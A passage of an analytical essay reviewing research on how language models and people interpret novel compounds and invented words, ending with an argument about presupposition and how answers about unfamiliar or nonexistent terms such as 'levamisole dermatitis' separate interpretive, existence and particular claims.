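The sample was also small. All 64 nonsense compounds were built from four real ones, and the 0.105 comes from 154 usable answers. Most importantly, no people took this version of the test. The human pattern is based on compounds made of real words.

People might have struggled as well. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested whether people and models could work out who is meant by descriptions that chain personal relations, such as "Ann's friend's parent". In one version of the task, people got about 89% right with English words but only 53% with abstract labels, while GPT-4.1 got everything right on the same items. In another version, GPT-4.1 scored about 99% on the most complex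 items with English words and 74% with abstract labels. A drop of this kind doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, because people showed one too.

Newer models have also done better with definitions in the prompt. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten invented idioms with their definitions, then used them in new sentences. In one, a teacher complained that students who wanted AI to summarise a novel were "trying to teleport Odysseus". GPT-4o explained that the students had chosen an efficient solution that missed the point of reading the book. It interpreted all ten idioms correctly, but ten is a very small sample, and the idioms used ordinary English words.

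Recent models can still fail when familiar words are replaced with invented ones. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on adjectives such as "asleep". English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same kind. The models followed the pattern for familiar adjectives but not for invented ones. The study mentions that people may recognise an invented word as belonging to this group when a model doesn't, which could confound the comparison. It also found that larger models were better at interpreting familiar words in unusual grammatical settings, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly with the new words.

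### A chocolate crocodile

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, used real words and asked how much of GPT-3's success came from copying. They collected 105 compounds that were rare or absent in C4, a very large collection of web text. Most came from Dhar and van der Plas, and the rest from old tweets. Crowd workers and GPT-3 each explained the compounds, and workers then judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

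Judges accepted 83.81% of GPT-3's explanations and 73.33% of the human ones, equivalent to 88 and 77 out of 105. GPT-3 scored 95.64% on established compounds, so it did worse on the unfamiliar ones.

Coil and Shwartz give good reasons to distrust the human figure, so the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-3 understood new compounds better than people do. They paid workers 12 cents per task and nothing for a skipped compound, which gave workers a reason to type any answer to a difficult one and move on. When the researchers read a sample of the human explanations, they found quite a few reasonable ones that the judges had rejected. They had also picked compounds that they could interpret themselves, so it is hard to believe that people really fail on more than a quarter of them. With only 105 compounds, some of the gap between GPT-3 and people could also be luck.

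To measure copying, Coil and Shwartz split the explanations into sequences of three, four and five words (n-grams) and looked them up in C4. Between 34% and 94% of the sequences appeared there, depending on their length and the set of compounds. Sequences from right answers appeared in C4 more often than sequences from wrong ones for established compounds, but less often for rare and novel compounds. This makes sense because the web contains definitions of established compounds for a model to repeat, but few or none of new ones.

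However, finding a sequence in the web corpus C4 hardly changes the chance that the answer is right. Of the sequences found there, 97% came from right answers for established compounds and 80% for novel ones, close to GPT-3's overall success rates of 96% and 84%.

A match in C4 is also weak evidence of copying, because anyone who explains a compound is likely to write "that is used for". Coil and Shwartz don't report how often the human explanations match C4, and C4 is only a substitute for GPT-3's training text. They conclude that GPT-3's success is largely due to copying definitions or parts of them. That seems too strong for the novel compounds, since they report that the sequences in correct answers for these compounds tended not to appear on the web at all.

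In the clearest case of copying, GPT-3 was asked about "chocolate crocodile" and answered "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa". This is a fair description of a crocodile, but it leaves out the chocolate. Coil and Shwartz compare this to a student who doesn't know the answer and writes down everything they remember about the topic.

### Changing one noun

Replacing both nouns with nonsense words removes nearly everything a model knows about the compound. In *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, replacing one noun in an established compound with the name of a broader category. "Apple orchard" became "pome orchard" (a pome is a fruit like an apple or pear) or "apple parcel", as in a parcel of land. A model that understands an apple orchard as an orchard that produces apples should be able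 to apply the same relation to the new compounds.

The models did not write their own explanations. They chose between paraphrases that the researchers had made from templates, such as "an oil that uses olives" and "an oil that is composed of olives". One way to find a model's choice is to compute its surprisal for each paraphrase, which is low when the model finds the wording likely. For a sentence of *n* tokens whose overall probability (again the product of the token probabilities) is P:

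surprisal = −(1/*n*) × log P

The paraphrase with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's answer. On 668 established compounds, three small models picked the right one out of nine between 38% and 45% of the time, while guessing would get 11%. The researchers also asked the models directly, after showing them one example:

| Model | Established compounds | New modifier ("pome orchard") | New head ("apple parcel") |
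|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 59% | 58% | 47% |
| Llama-2 | 41% | 16% | 14% |
| Falcon | 15% | 5% | 8% |

Rambelli and colleagues conclude that the models have serious limitations with new compounds. That is true of Llama-2 and Falcon, but Mistral did about as well with a new modifier as it did on established compounds. The comparison isn't exact, since there were only 64 new compounds, covering four relations instead of nine. Mistral also tended to answer "intended for", which helped it when that was the right relation.

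The scoring is also open to question. The researchers derived "glove container" from "glove box" and expected the answer "a container that contains gloves". Given three examples, Mistral chose "a container intended for gloves" and got no credit. Most people would surely accept that answer. Rambelli and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single correct relation for each compound and that a compound can have several acceptable ones. *What Mechanisms Underlie Linguistic Generalization In Large Language Models?* (Rambelli, 2024) presents preliminary results in which Italian students of English also leaned towards "intended for".

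Rambelli and Bolognesi (2025) later added the missing human comparison. In *How analogy drives language comprehension*, they gave 252 compounds, half of them new, to 24 native speakers of English, 34 Italian high school students and Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025. Native speakers mostly agreed with each other, while the students' answers varied more. Qwen's choices were closer to the native speakers' on established compounds but to the students' on new ones. The students tended to prefer literal readings. For example, they took "product jug" to mean a jug made of product, while native speakers chose a jug intended for product.

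The slides for this talk say that Qwen "hallucinates" on new compounds, and give the example of "container phone", which Qwen took to mean a phone that uses a container, perhaps for data storage. This is an odd reading, but Qwen wrote that the phrase "can be interpreted" this way and that the container "likely" had such a use. Making a poor guess and marking it as a guess is quite different from inventing Biden's live stream.

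### What the model represents

A model can also hold information that it fails to use in its answers. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) found that they could recover the relation between a compound's two nouns from a language model's internal states, and did so better after the model had processed both nouns in the same sentence. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found that models reliably formed internal representations that combined an adjective and a noun, but did not consistently succeed at tasks that required the combination.

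In *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words in context. They replaced a compound such as "snowman" with a paraphrase such as "man MADE OF snow" and measured how much the embedding changed. More plausible paraphrases changed it less, as they should if the embedding captures how the two nouns are related. But the effect was much weaker for new compounds, on which older, simpler models did better than both language models tested, BERT and Llama-2-13b. In the doctoral thesis *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, Ciapparelli takes this as a sign that large language models struggle when they have to combine concepts without having seen the result before.

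This is reasonable evidence about those two models, but more capable models might behave differently. Even Qwen3-30B, the newest model in these compound studies, is fairly small.

### Telling a rule from a good memory

People may also interpret new compounds partly by recombining memories. Rambelli illustrates a theory of Gagné's with "mud man". Someone who thinks of a milkman will take the phrase to mean a man who delivers mud, while someone who thinks of a garbage man will take it to mean a man who collects mud. If people can understand new compounds by analogy with old ones, it is unfair to call the same method parroting in a model.

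*Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) tested whether analogy alone can answer questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf, using phrases that never appear in a large corpus. The researchers built a program that answered by analogy with other adjective-noun phrases. It did worse on the new phrases than the best language model in an earlier study, and they concluded that such models probably use some kind of composition, combining the meanings of the two words. A better analogy program might close the gap, but this comparison is more informative than counting n-grams because it measures the model against a specific account of what memory alone could achieve.

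A stronger test of compounds would keep the logic of the nonsense strings without their unnecessary difficulties. Suppose an experimenter invents a pronounceable word, "blick", and tells a model in one conversation that a blick is a heavy pan and in another that it is a root vegetable. People would presumably take "stew blick" to mean a pan for cooking stew under the first definition and a vegetable to put in stew under the second. Because the word is new to the model and the modifier stays the same, only the definition can explain a change in the model's answer.

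The experimenter should also reverse the order, since a "blick stew" ought to be a stew. Li and colleagues suggest a check of this kind with "duck potato" and "potato duck". People should take the same test with the same definitions, and judges should accept any reasonable reading. If the model's answers then shifted as people's do, over many invented words and several kinds of head noun, that would be good evidence of a rule. If people could explain both "stew skillet" and "stew blick" but the model could explain only the first, its success would probably depend on what it had read about skillets.

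## How people and models interpret invented words

Someone who has never heard of a "stew blick" knows what stew is, but "blick" alone contains no familiar noun, and no dictionary lists it. People can still draw on the word's grammatical form, its sound and spelling, and the text around it. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength, and a person or a model can use one of them well without having any idea what the word means.

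### One wug, two wugs

The best-known experiment with invented words is about grammar. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko showed children a drawing of a bird-like creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to complete a sentence with the plural. She used invented words because children could have memorised a real plural such as "witches", but would need a rule to form "gutches".

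Of the children, who were four to seven years old, 91% said "wugs". Only 36% could give the plural of "tass", although 91% could give the plural of "glass". Most of the others said "two tass". They could add an "s" to a new word but not yet an "es", so they had apparently learned "glasses" as a separate word.

The children could learn what a wug was only from the pictures. A child who says "wugs" has worked out that the word names something countable, but the plural would be the same whatever countable thing it named.

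In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test, without the pictures, to 160 adults and six language models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. In the English version, a sottle appeared in somebody's garden one day and another the next, and the correct answer was the plural, "sottles". People's accuracy ranged from 84.8% in English to 95.7% in Spanish. Five of the models did about as well as people overall, and better than people in English. The sixth, BERT, got almost nothing right, probably because it fills a gap with a single token from its vocabulary, which has no entry for "sottles".

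The test by Pantelidou and colleagues may have been easier than it looks, because they made their words by changing the first consonant of real ones. A model could form the plural of "rospital" or "fomputer" by copying that of "hospital" or "computer". The claim in the paper's title is also weakly supported, since it rests on only four languages and the models did best in Spanish, which has far fewer speakers than English.

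Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, made this kind of copying much harder. They taught people the verb "blorked" in active sentences, where the subject was always something white and the object something red. Wilson and Frank know of no English verb that works this way. People then had to place the same nouns in passive sentences, where something "has been blorked by" something else, and did so about as accurately as in active sentences. Some participants thought they knew what "blorked" meant and others had no idea, but having a meaning in mind did not reliably help.

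All the language models in the study were less accurate on the passive sentences. Some succeeded only in another version, where people blorked drinks and the verb could behave like "sip". This resembles GPT-3's trouble with nonsense strings inside compounds, where success also seemed to depend on familiar words. However, the models were small (the largest had 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so a current chatbot might well do better. The human result matters more here because it shows that people can use a verb correctly without knowing what it means.

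### What a string of letters suggests

A word's sound and spelling can give weak evidence about its meaning. For example, several English words that begin with "gl" relate to light, such as "glow", "glitter" and "gleam". Someone who has picked up this pattern might expect an unfamiliar "gl" word to relate to light too.

Psychologists estimate the strength of such patterns with fastText, a program that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. It learns the vectors from a large body of text, so that words found in similar contexts get similar vectors. It also learns a vector for each short sequence of letters, called a character n-gram. For a known word, fastText adds the vectors of its n-grams to a vector for the whole word. An invented word has no whole-word vector, so the program adds up only the n-grams. With n-grams of five letters, the calculation for "futmaw" is:

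v(futmaw) = v(futma) + v(utmaw) + …

The dots stand for n-grams that include a marker for the start or end of the word. To compare two words, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the words are unrelated.

Gatti, Rodio and colleagues (2024), in *On humans' (explicit) intuitions about the meaning of novel words*, tested whether people's intuitions match fastText's similarity scores. In each of 50 trials, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and two invented ones, such as "zuffa" (a scuffle) with "umalo" and "tallarni", and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning to the real one. One invented word always had a cosine of at least .20 with the real word, and the other had a cosine of .05 or less. People chose the word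 with the higher cosine 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 60 people saw one invented word and chose between two real ones, and they chose the one with the higher cosine 58% of the time.

To rule out simpler explanations, Gatti and colleagues tried to exclude invented words with recognisable suffixes, and they allowed neither option to rhyme with the target or share its first letter. They also repeated the analysis with versions of fastText trained on Finnish and Basque, which did not reliably match people's choices. The effect therefore seems to come from experience with Italian, not from a universal link between sounds and meanings.

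Resemblance to particular words may explain part of the effect. When Gatti and colleagues replaced the n-grams with the average vector of the five real words spelled most similarly, the predictions matched 60% of choices between invented words but were not reliably better than chance for choices between real words.

These percentages measure agreement, not correctness, because "umalo" has no correct meaning. The researchers selected trials in which the two cosines clearly differed, so people would probably agree with fastText less often about invented words picked at random.

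People can also define invented words. In *Meaning beyond lexicality*, De Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) used 18 language models to measure how close these definitions were to the words. They found that people's definitions of an invented word were closer to it than definitions of other words were, and confirmed the result in a second study. But a definition can meet this test and still be one that few other people would have written.

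### How much people agree about "umalo"

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, measured how evenly the answers in the two Italian experiments were split. If *p* is the proportion of people who chose the option on the left, the entropy of their answers is:

H = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when the answers are split evenly. The mean was about 0.87 bits in both experiments, which sounds like almost no agreement. But entropy changes very slowly near an even split:

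| Split between the two options | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1.00 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.97 |
| 71 to 29 | 0.87 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.72 |
| 95 to 5 | 0.29 |

An item at the mean therefore had a modest majority of about 71%. Responses to a few items were close to consensus, with the lowest entropy in the experiments at 0.29, and responses to others were split exactly in half.

The participants' lean toward one option is too large to be chance, since the mean entropy would have been about 0.99 if 60 people had tossed coins. Chen and colleagues also split the participants randomly into two halves. The halves largely agreed on which option was more popular for each item, with correlations of .85 when the options were invented words and .90 when they were real words.

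People's disagreement, which the entropy measures, also limits how well any program could do on this test. Even one that always gave the majority's answer would match individual people only about 70% of the time, so fastText's 66% is close to the best possible score.

### Five language models take the test

Chen and colleagues gave the same trials to five language models from 2024 and 2025. They used two prompts, one of which asked the model to answer as a native Italian speaker, but this made no reliable difference. The table shows how often each model agreed with individual people, with the lower and higher result from the two prompts:

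| | Options were invented words | Options were real words |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2–53.8% | 56.4–59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2–54.3% | 55.5–58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5–52.8% | 55.5–58.3% |
| o4-mini | 54.2–56.1% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Minerva-7B | 54.8–58.8% | 44.3–50.7% |

Only Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English, was reliably above chance when both options were invented, and only with one prompt. When the options were real words, the other four models agreed with people about as often as fastText did.

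When Chen and colleagues ran each test three times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 60% of the items, depending on the model, prompt and experiment. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so some of these answers were close to guesses.

The comparison favours fastText somewhat, because Gatti and colleagues used it to select the items. This doesn't explain why GPT-4o scored near 50%, since people's answers showed that the items contained a usable cue. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models mostly lack people's sensitivity to parts of words. This seems right for the choices between invented words, though newer models might do better.

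One possible explanation is tokenization. fastText uses every overlapping n-gram in a word, but a language model receives only one division of the word into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian suffix for small things. The attempt to exclude suffixes seems to have missed this word. The same tokenizer splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests a meaning in Italian. Real words can also lose a cue this way. The tokenizer keeps the "gl" together when it splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", but not when it splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen".

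Chen and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it, though they could have checked whether the models agreed with people more often on words like "mesetta" than on words like "silargloipe". They cite earlier work by David Haslett in which models failed to detect the similarity between French "entrons" and "portons", apparently because the shared ending "-ons" was absorbed into the token "rons". Another possible explanation is that most of the models were trained on much less Italian than English. Minerva's better result with invented options fits this, but the effect was small, and it narrowly missed statistical significance when Chen and colleagues used only the items that all five models had answered properly.

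The difference between 50% and 66% hardly matters to someone who asks a chatbot what "umalo" means. Choosing between two options is much easier than defining a word, and even people who choose the same option for "umalo" would probably define it differently.

### Endings that carry meaning

A recognisable prefix or suffix gives much better evidence. One of Berko's cards showed a man balancing a ball on his nose, an activity she called "zibbing". All twelve adults in her study called a man who does this for a living a "zibber". Only 11% of the children did, and many of the rest used real words such as "clown" or "acrobat".

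Adults could tell from the suffix "-er" how "zibber" relates to "zib", but they knew what zibbing was only because they had seen the picture. Without it, they could say that a zibber is someone who zibs, or perhaps a tool for zibbing, as a stapler is for stapling. Readers can guess more about a word made entirely of familiar parts. *Evaluating Lexical Proficiency in Neural Language Models* (Ciaccio, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta, 2025) gives the example of "seismophony", which a reader who knows "seismic" and "symphony" could take to mean the sound of an earthquake. The chatbot's explanation of "actorive" was also based on the word's familiar parts.

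Ciaccio and colleagues trained small Italian language models to write dictionary definitions, then tested them on dictionary words left out of that training and on 100 words that entered the language after 2020. They scored each definition from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording it shared with a reference definition. The average was 38 for dictionary words and 20 for the new ones. Some of this drop may have little to do with how well the models interpret word parts. Many of the new words came from politics and the pandemic, and several were foreign, so knowing Italian suffixes would not help much with them. A correct definition also scores lower if its wording differs from the reference.

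Endings can also affect experiments meant to test sound and spelling. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, asked 281 students which nonce words they associated with hearing, taste, hand movements and other categories. The students' choices correlated with BERT-based predictions in six of eleven categories. But the words included "caeduseousness" and "crilollering", so some students may have been responding to "-ness" or "-ing" rather than to the unfamiliar letters. The strongest correlation, .73, was for sensations inside the body. This category includes feelings, and many English words for feelings end in "-ness".

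### Learning a word from a sentence or two

A reader can learn far more about a word's meaning from the surrounding text than from its letters, and even the grammar of the sentence helps. In "she blorked that it would rain", "blorked" probably describes thinking or speaking, because English verbs followed by a "that" clause usually do. Wilson and Frank describe a similar idea, which Lila Gleitman and her colleagues used to explain how children could learn a word like "think" that refers to nothing they can see.

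Children can learn something about a word from a single encounter, which psychologists call fast mapping. In *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), nursery teachers used "chromium" to mean olive green. While setting up for snacks, for example, a teacher would point out two trays and ask a child to bring "the chromium one", not the red one. The child could infer from the request that "chromium" was a colour and which colour it was, but could also get the right tray just by avoiding the red one.

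Seven to ten days later, an experimenter asked 19 three-year-olds to point to the chromium colour, and eight chose olive. But six of 20 children who had never heard the word also chose olive, presumably because it stood out from the other colours, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Other tests gave somewhat better evidence of learning. In one, four of the eight children who understood a question about which words were colours accepted "chromium" but rejected the invented word "tearval". After two more encounters, one child had learned the word completely, two others had decided that it was another word for green, and eight seemed to have learned nothing.

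At least in this study, fast mapping is therefore less impressive than its name suggests. Most of the children who learned something learned only part of the meaning, and some learned a wrong one. *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* found that learners tended to settle on a single meaning and keep it until something contradicted it, without remembering the alternatives. A person who does this could easily become more confident than the evidence justifies.

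Testing whether language models can learn a word this way is harder, because a model may have seen the word before. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method called Minnow, which trains models to learn a new word from a few example sentences. The researchers acknowledge that existing large models might recall the test words from earlier training. To avoid this problem, they also trained models from scratch on text that excluded the test words, so those models had to rely on the examples. Models that read only text also can't be shown an olive-green tray, as the nursery children were.

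### From "zib" to a ball on the nose

Suppose "zib" could name any of 10,000 activities, and its spelling makes one of them twice as likely as each of the others. That activity has a probability of only 2 in 10,001, or about 0.02%. So a preference that shows up clearly when people choose between two options is almost useless for deciding what the word means. Somebody who has only the string "zib" should say they don't know its meaning.

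The suffix "-er" allows a reader to be fairly confident that a zibber is a person or thing that zibs, but it gives no information about what zibbing is. A definition such as "a zibber is a person who juggles" would combine a good inference with a wild guess.

The reader might then find the sentence "The zibber zibbed a ball on his nose until the crowd clapped." The zibber is clearly not a tool, and only a handful of activities fit. If five remain, and the spelling makes one of them twice as likely as each of the others, that one has a probability of 2 in 6, or about 33%. This is up from 0.02%, and almost all of the increase comes from the sentence. It is enough for a useful guess but not for a flat statement, because the zibber might have been balancing, bouncing or spinning the ball. A second sentence, in which a waiter zibs a tray of full glasses on one hand, would make balancing much more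 likely than bouncing or spinning.

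## What a name can and cannot tell you

The sentence about the waiter would help a reader work out what "zib" means. It would not show that anyone besides its writer uses the word, or indicate who coined it or when. Claims about an unfamiliar term therefore fall into three kinds: those about its meaning, its use and its origin.

An interpretive claim is about what a term would or could mean. An existence claim is that people use the term, or that the thing it names is real. A particular claim gives a specific fact about the thing that its name does not reveal, such as a date, a place, a discoverer or a number. The argument for treating these claims differently has four premises:

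1. The parts of a name are evidence for interpretive claims.
2. They are weak evidence for existence claims.
3. They are almost no evidence for particular claims.
4. A speaker should not state a claim as known without evidence for that claim.

If the premises are right, evaluators should judge each claim in an answer separately. When an answer interprets a term well and then invents a date, they should credit the interpretation and fault the date.

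The fourth premise is a rule about speaking, and the argument needs it because the other three only describe evidence. The rule has exceptions. Someone writing a comic history of a made-up festival can invent dates freely, because readers know the history isn't real. But most people who ask a chatbot about a term want to find out about it.

### Four test names

"Chocolate crocodile", which GPT-3 once explained as a large reptile, is an easy case for the first premise. Most readers would take it to mean a piece of chocolate in the shape of a crocodile, and a few might think of a brown crocodile. The name doesn't show that anybody sells one, though a reader who knows that confectioners make chocolate rabbits could reasonably guess that somebody does. Neither the name nor that knowledge supports a claim about who made the first one.

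The other three names come from a test set that Jung and Gonen (2026) present in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They generated tens of thousands of names by recombining parts of real ones, and treated a name as non-existent if it never appeared in a very large collection of text.

In the name "levamisole dermatitis", levamisole is a drug against parasitic worms that doctors also used for its effects on the immune system, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A reader who knows both words would probably guess that the drug causes the inflammation. *Recurrent Thrombotic Vasculopathy in a Former Cocaine User* mentions that doctors have also used levamisole to treat skin diseases, so the name could instead mean dermatitis treated with the drug. But people seldom name a disease after its treatment, so the first reading is better.

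It is also true, since reports on levamisole's toxicity list skin rashes and dermatitis among its adverse reactions, according to *IgE-Mediated Reaction to Levamisole*. The exact phrase may be missing from the text collection that Jung and Gonen searched, but the condition it describes is real. They acknowledge that their method can let through real concepts that the collection did not capture.

Doctors call the best-known skin condition linked to the drug by a different name, levamisole-induced vasculitis, which means an inflammation of the blood vessels. *Levamisole-Induced Vasculitis* connects the condition with cocaine, because as much as 70% of street cocaine in the United States contains levamisole. But *Distinctive vasculopathy with systemic involvement due to levamisole long-term therapy* describes a nine-year-old boy who took levamisole for a kidney disease and had never been exposed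 to cocaine. About a year into treatment, he developed eruptions on his ears and cheek that were compatible with vasculitis. Nobody could infer the link to cocaine, or that the ears can be affected, from the words "levamisole" and "dermatitis".

Nor could anyone infer from the name when doctors first reported the vasculitis. *Levamisole-induced leukocytoclastic vasculitis and neutropenia in a patient with cocaine use* dates the first report to 1978, in a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Even published sources can disagree about a date. *Recurrent Thrombotic Vasculopathy* says that levamisole left the human market in 1999, while *Levamisole-Adulterated Cocaine* says that it was removed from the American market in 2000.

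"Entermolecule chemistry" supports much less interpretation. Jung and Gonen's program combined "enteric", which means relating to the intestines, with "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then used it to replace "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". Someone who didn't know this might read "enter" as the ordinary verb, or assume a misspelling of "intermolecular", which chemists use for what happens between molecules. The term presumably refers to a kind of chemistry that involves molecules, as nearly all chemistry does, but a reader can't tell from the name whether it concerns intestines, entering something, or interactions between molecules.

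The last name, "Methods in Intelligent Human", belongs to an invented conference. The program joined "Methods in", a phrase found in the names of several real conferences, to "Intelligent Human". A reader who wasn't told it was a conference could just as easily take it for a textbook or a university course. The topic probably involves people and intelligence, perhaps artificial intelligence, but the phrase seems to lack a final noun. If anything, this counts against the conference's existence, because organisers usually check the name before they publish it.

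### How weak is the evidence for existence?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the second premise more exact. Let "form" stand for the fact that a name looks natural. Then:

odds(real | form) = odds(real) × P(form | real) / P(form | invented)

The fraction at the end measures how much the form of the name helps. Suppose half of the unfamiliar terms users ask about are real, and 80% of the real ones and 60% of the invented ones look natural. A natural-looking name then raises the odds that a term is real from 1 to 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, and the probability from 50% to 57%.

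If invented names look exactly as natural as real ones, the fraction is 1 and a name's form is no evidence of whether the term is real. Jung and Gonen's invented names may come close. They asked two fluent English speakers to rate these names and some rare real terms, and found no reliable difference in how plausible or specific they seemed, though two raters could easily miss a small difference. The raters did find invented names for things like events and films less specific than real ones, so form sometimes gives a little evidence.

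The starting odds matter far more, and they can't be learned from the name. If the user is copying terms from a medical textbook, perhaps 95% of them are real, and the same fraction raises the probability only to 96%. If the user is testing a chatbot, the starting odds are much lower.

Whether a name is in use and whether the thing it names exists are separate questions. "Levamisole dermatitis" may be a name that hardly anyone uses for something real, while chemists used the word "phlogiston" for decades before concluding that there was no such substance. An answer of "this doesn't exist" should therefore make clear whether "this" refers to the name or the thing.

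### Names that mislead

The first premise has more exceptions than the other two, including the chocolate crocodile itself. The head noun suggests a kind of crocodile, but the object is only shaped like one. Exocentric compounds such as "ladyfinger" are even harder to interpret.

Adjectives like "fake" cause a similar problem. A simple theory of how an adjective combines with a noun treats each word as a set of things and keeps whatever is in both sets:

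red car = {things that are red} ∩ {things that are cars}

This works for "red car" but fails for "fake passport", because a fake passport is not in the set of passports. Linguists call such adjectives privative, and often count "former" and "mock" among them. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* credits the point to Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee (1995) and mentions several later attempts to repair the theory. Whether an adjective is privative can also depend on the noun, since artificial light is light but an artificial flower is not a flower.

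These adjectives weaken the first premise less than they seem to. People who know the word "fake" expect a fake passport to be useless at a border, so they work out the meaning from the parts, using a more complicated rule than intersection. Language models can also interpret some of these phrases. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found that models generalise to new pairs of adjective and noun, although they don't reproduce the full spread of human answers.

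Established technical terms are a more serious difficulty. Ringworm is a fungal infection, not a worm. Hay fever is an allergy, usually to pollen, and doesn't normally cause a fever. Someone who sees "ringworm" for the first time and reasons carefully from its parts will conclude that the patient has a worm, and might look for a deworming drug like levamisole when the patient needs an antifungal cream.

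So a plausible reading of a real but rare term can be plainly wrong. A reading of a new coinage such as "stew skillet" can't be wrong in the same way, because the phrase has no established meaning. Whoever coins a phrase has a reason to make it easy to interpret, while an old technical term may come from a discarded theory or a forgotten joke. The parts of a name are therefore better evidence of meaning in new coinages than in old terms, but a reader who doesn't recognise a term usually can't tell whether it is new or old.

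As with the made-up idioms, the wording of the guess matters. "Ringworm would be some sort of worm" is a fair description of what the word's parts suggest, but "Ringworm means a kind of worm" is false.

### Names with a date or place in them

Some names seem to reveal particular facts. Jung and Gonen also invented the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", which would very probably take place in Melbourne and probably show horror films. By the definition above, the location doesn't count as a particular claim, because the name reveals it, so the third premise is partly true by definition. We still have to check whether names usually leave out the dates, places and discoverers that people ask about. This is mostly true of drugs, diseases and foods, but often not of elections, sports events and festivals.

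Even an explicit date, place or person in a name can mislead. The 2020 Summer Olympics took place in 2021. The Jerusalem artichoke comes from North America. People had recorded Halley's Comet many centuries before Edmond Halley worked out its orbit, so he did not discover it. A model can therefore more safely use a festival's name to answer "Where would a festival with this name be?" than "Where is this festival?"

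A name can also narrow down a date without giving it. A skin disease that levamisole causes can't be older than levamisole, so someone who knows the drug's history can rule out the nineteenth century. This is why the third premise includes the word "almost". But if thirty possible years remain and none stands out, a guess at the exact year will be right about one time in thirty. Someone in that position could honestly make the weaker claim "probably some time after the drug came into use", which has some support.

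### "When was it discovered?"

Users' questions about a term often assume that it exists. "When was levamisole dermatitis discovered?", for example, assumes that somebody discovered it. Philosophers and linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "As we wrote this", where "as" requires that there was a time when the authors wrote it. A name can also introduce a presupposition. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) uses the sentence "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. On the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account, the sentence would be neither true nor false if Kepler had never lived.

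People generally accept presuppositions without objection. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), describes a conversation as having a "score", which includes everything the participants are taking for granted. Under Lewis's rule of accommodation, if someone says something that requires a presupposition *P* that nobody was making before, *P* normally becomes part of the score at once. If a speaker says that all Fred's children are asleep, the listeners start taking for granted that Fred has children. It would then be odd for the speaker to add "and Fred has children".

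Lewis contrasts this with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, called balls. A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and the count is still three. In a conversation, though, acting as if something were already agreed can make it agreed.

The rule applies only "within certain limits", which Lewis leaves mostly open, and only if nobody objects. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, von Fintel (2006) describes two situations in which listeners are likely to accept a presupposition. In one, they have no view on the matter, assume that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker. Von Fintel's example is someone who apologises for being late because "I had to take my daughter to the doctor". Listeners accept that the speaker has a daughter because people generally know whether they have one. In the other situation, the presupposition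 is irrelevant to what the listeners care about, and they would rather continue the conversation than argue.

Neither situation fits a sincere question about the discovery of levamisole dermatitis. The user may have seen the phrase once in a badly written document, and is asking the chatbot because they expect it to be better informed. If the chatbot accepts the presupposition that the disease exists, it is relying on a user who is relying on it, and the disease's existence goes unchecked. Whether the disease exists also matters to the answer, because a disease that doesn't exist has no date of discovery.

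Accommodation also cannot make a disease real. Von Fintel quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason, who points out that acting as if a tyre were not flat does not repair it. People in a conversation can start to take the existence of levamisole dermatitis for granted, but this does not change the medical literature.

In other cases, it is reasonable to go along with an unfamiliar term. A cook who asks how to clean a stew skillet knows what is in the kitchen. A child who asks what a chocolate crocodile would eat isn't relying on one existing. Someone who asks how much it would weigh can also get a useful answer, based only on its size and the density of chocolate. Going along is a mistake when the answer requires the thing to be real and nobody in the conversation has reason to think it is.

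An answer can also imply that something exists without saying so. "Doctors discovered levamisole dermatitis in 1978" states a date and presupposes that a disease by that name exists. Anyone checking the answer claim by claim has to list both, because the user will come away believing both.

### Do models go along too?

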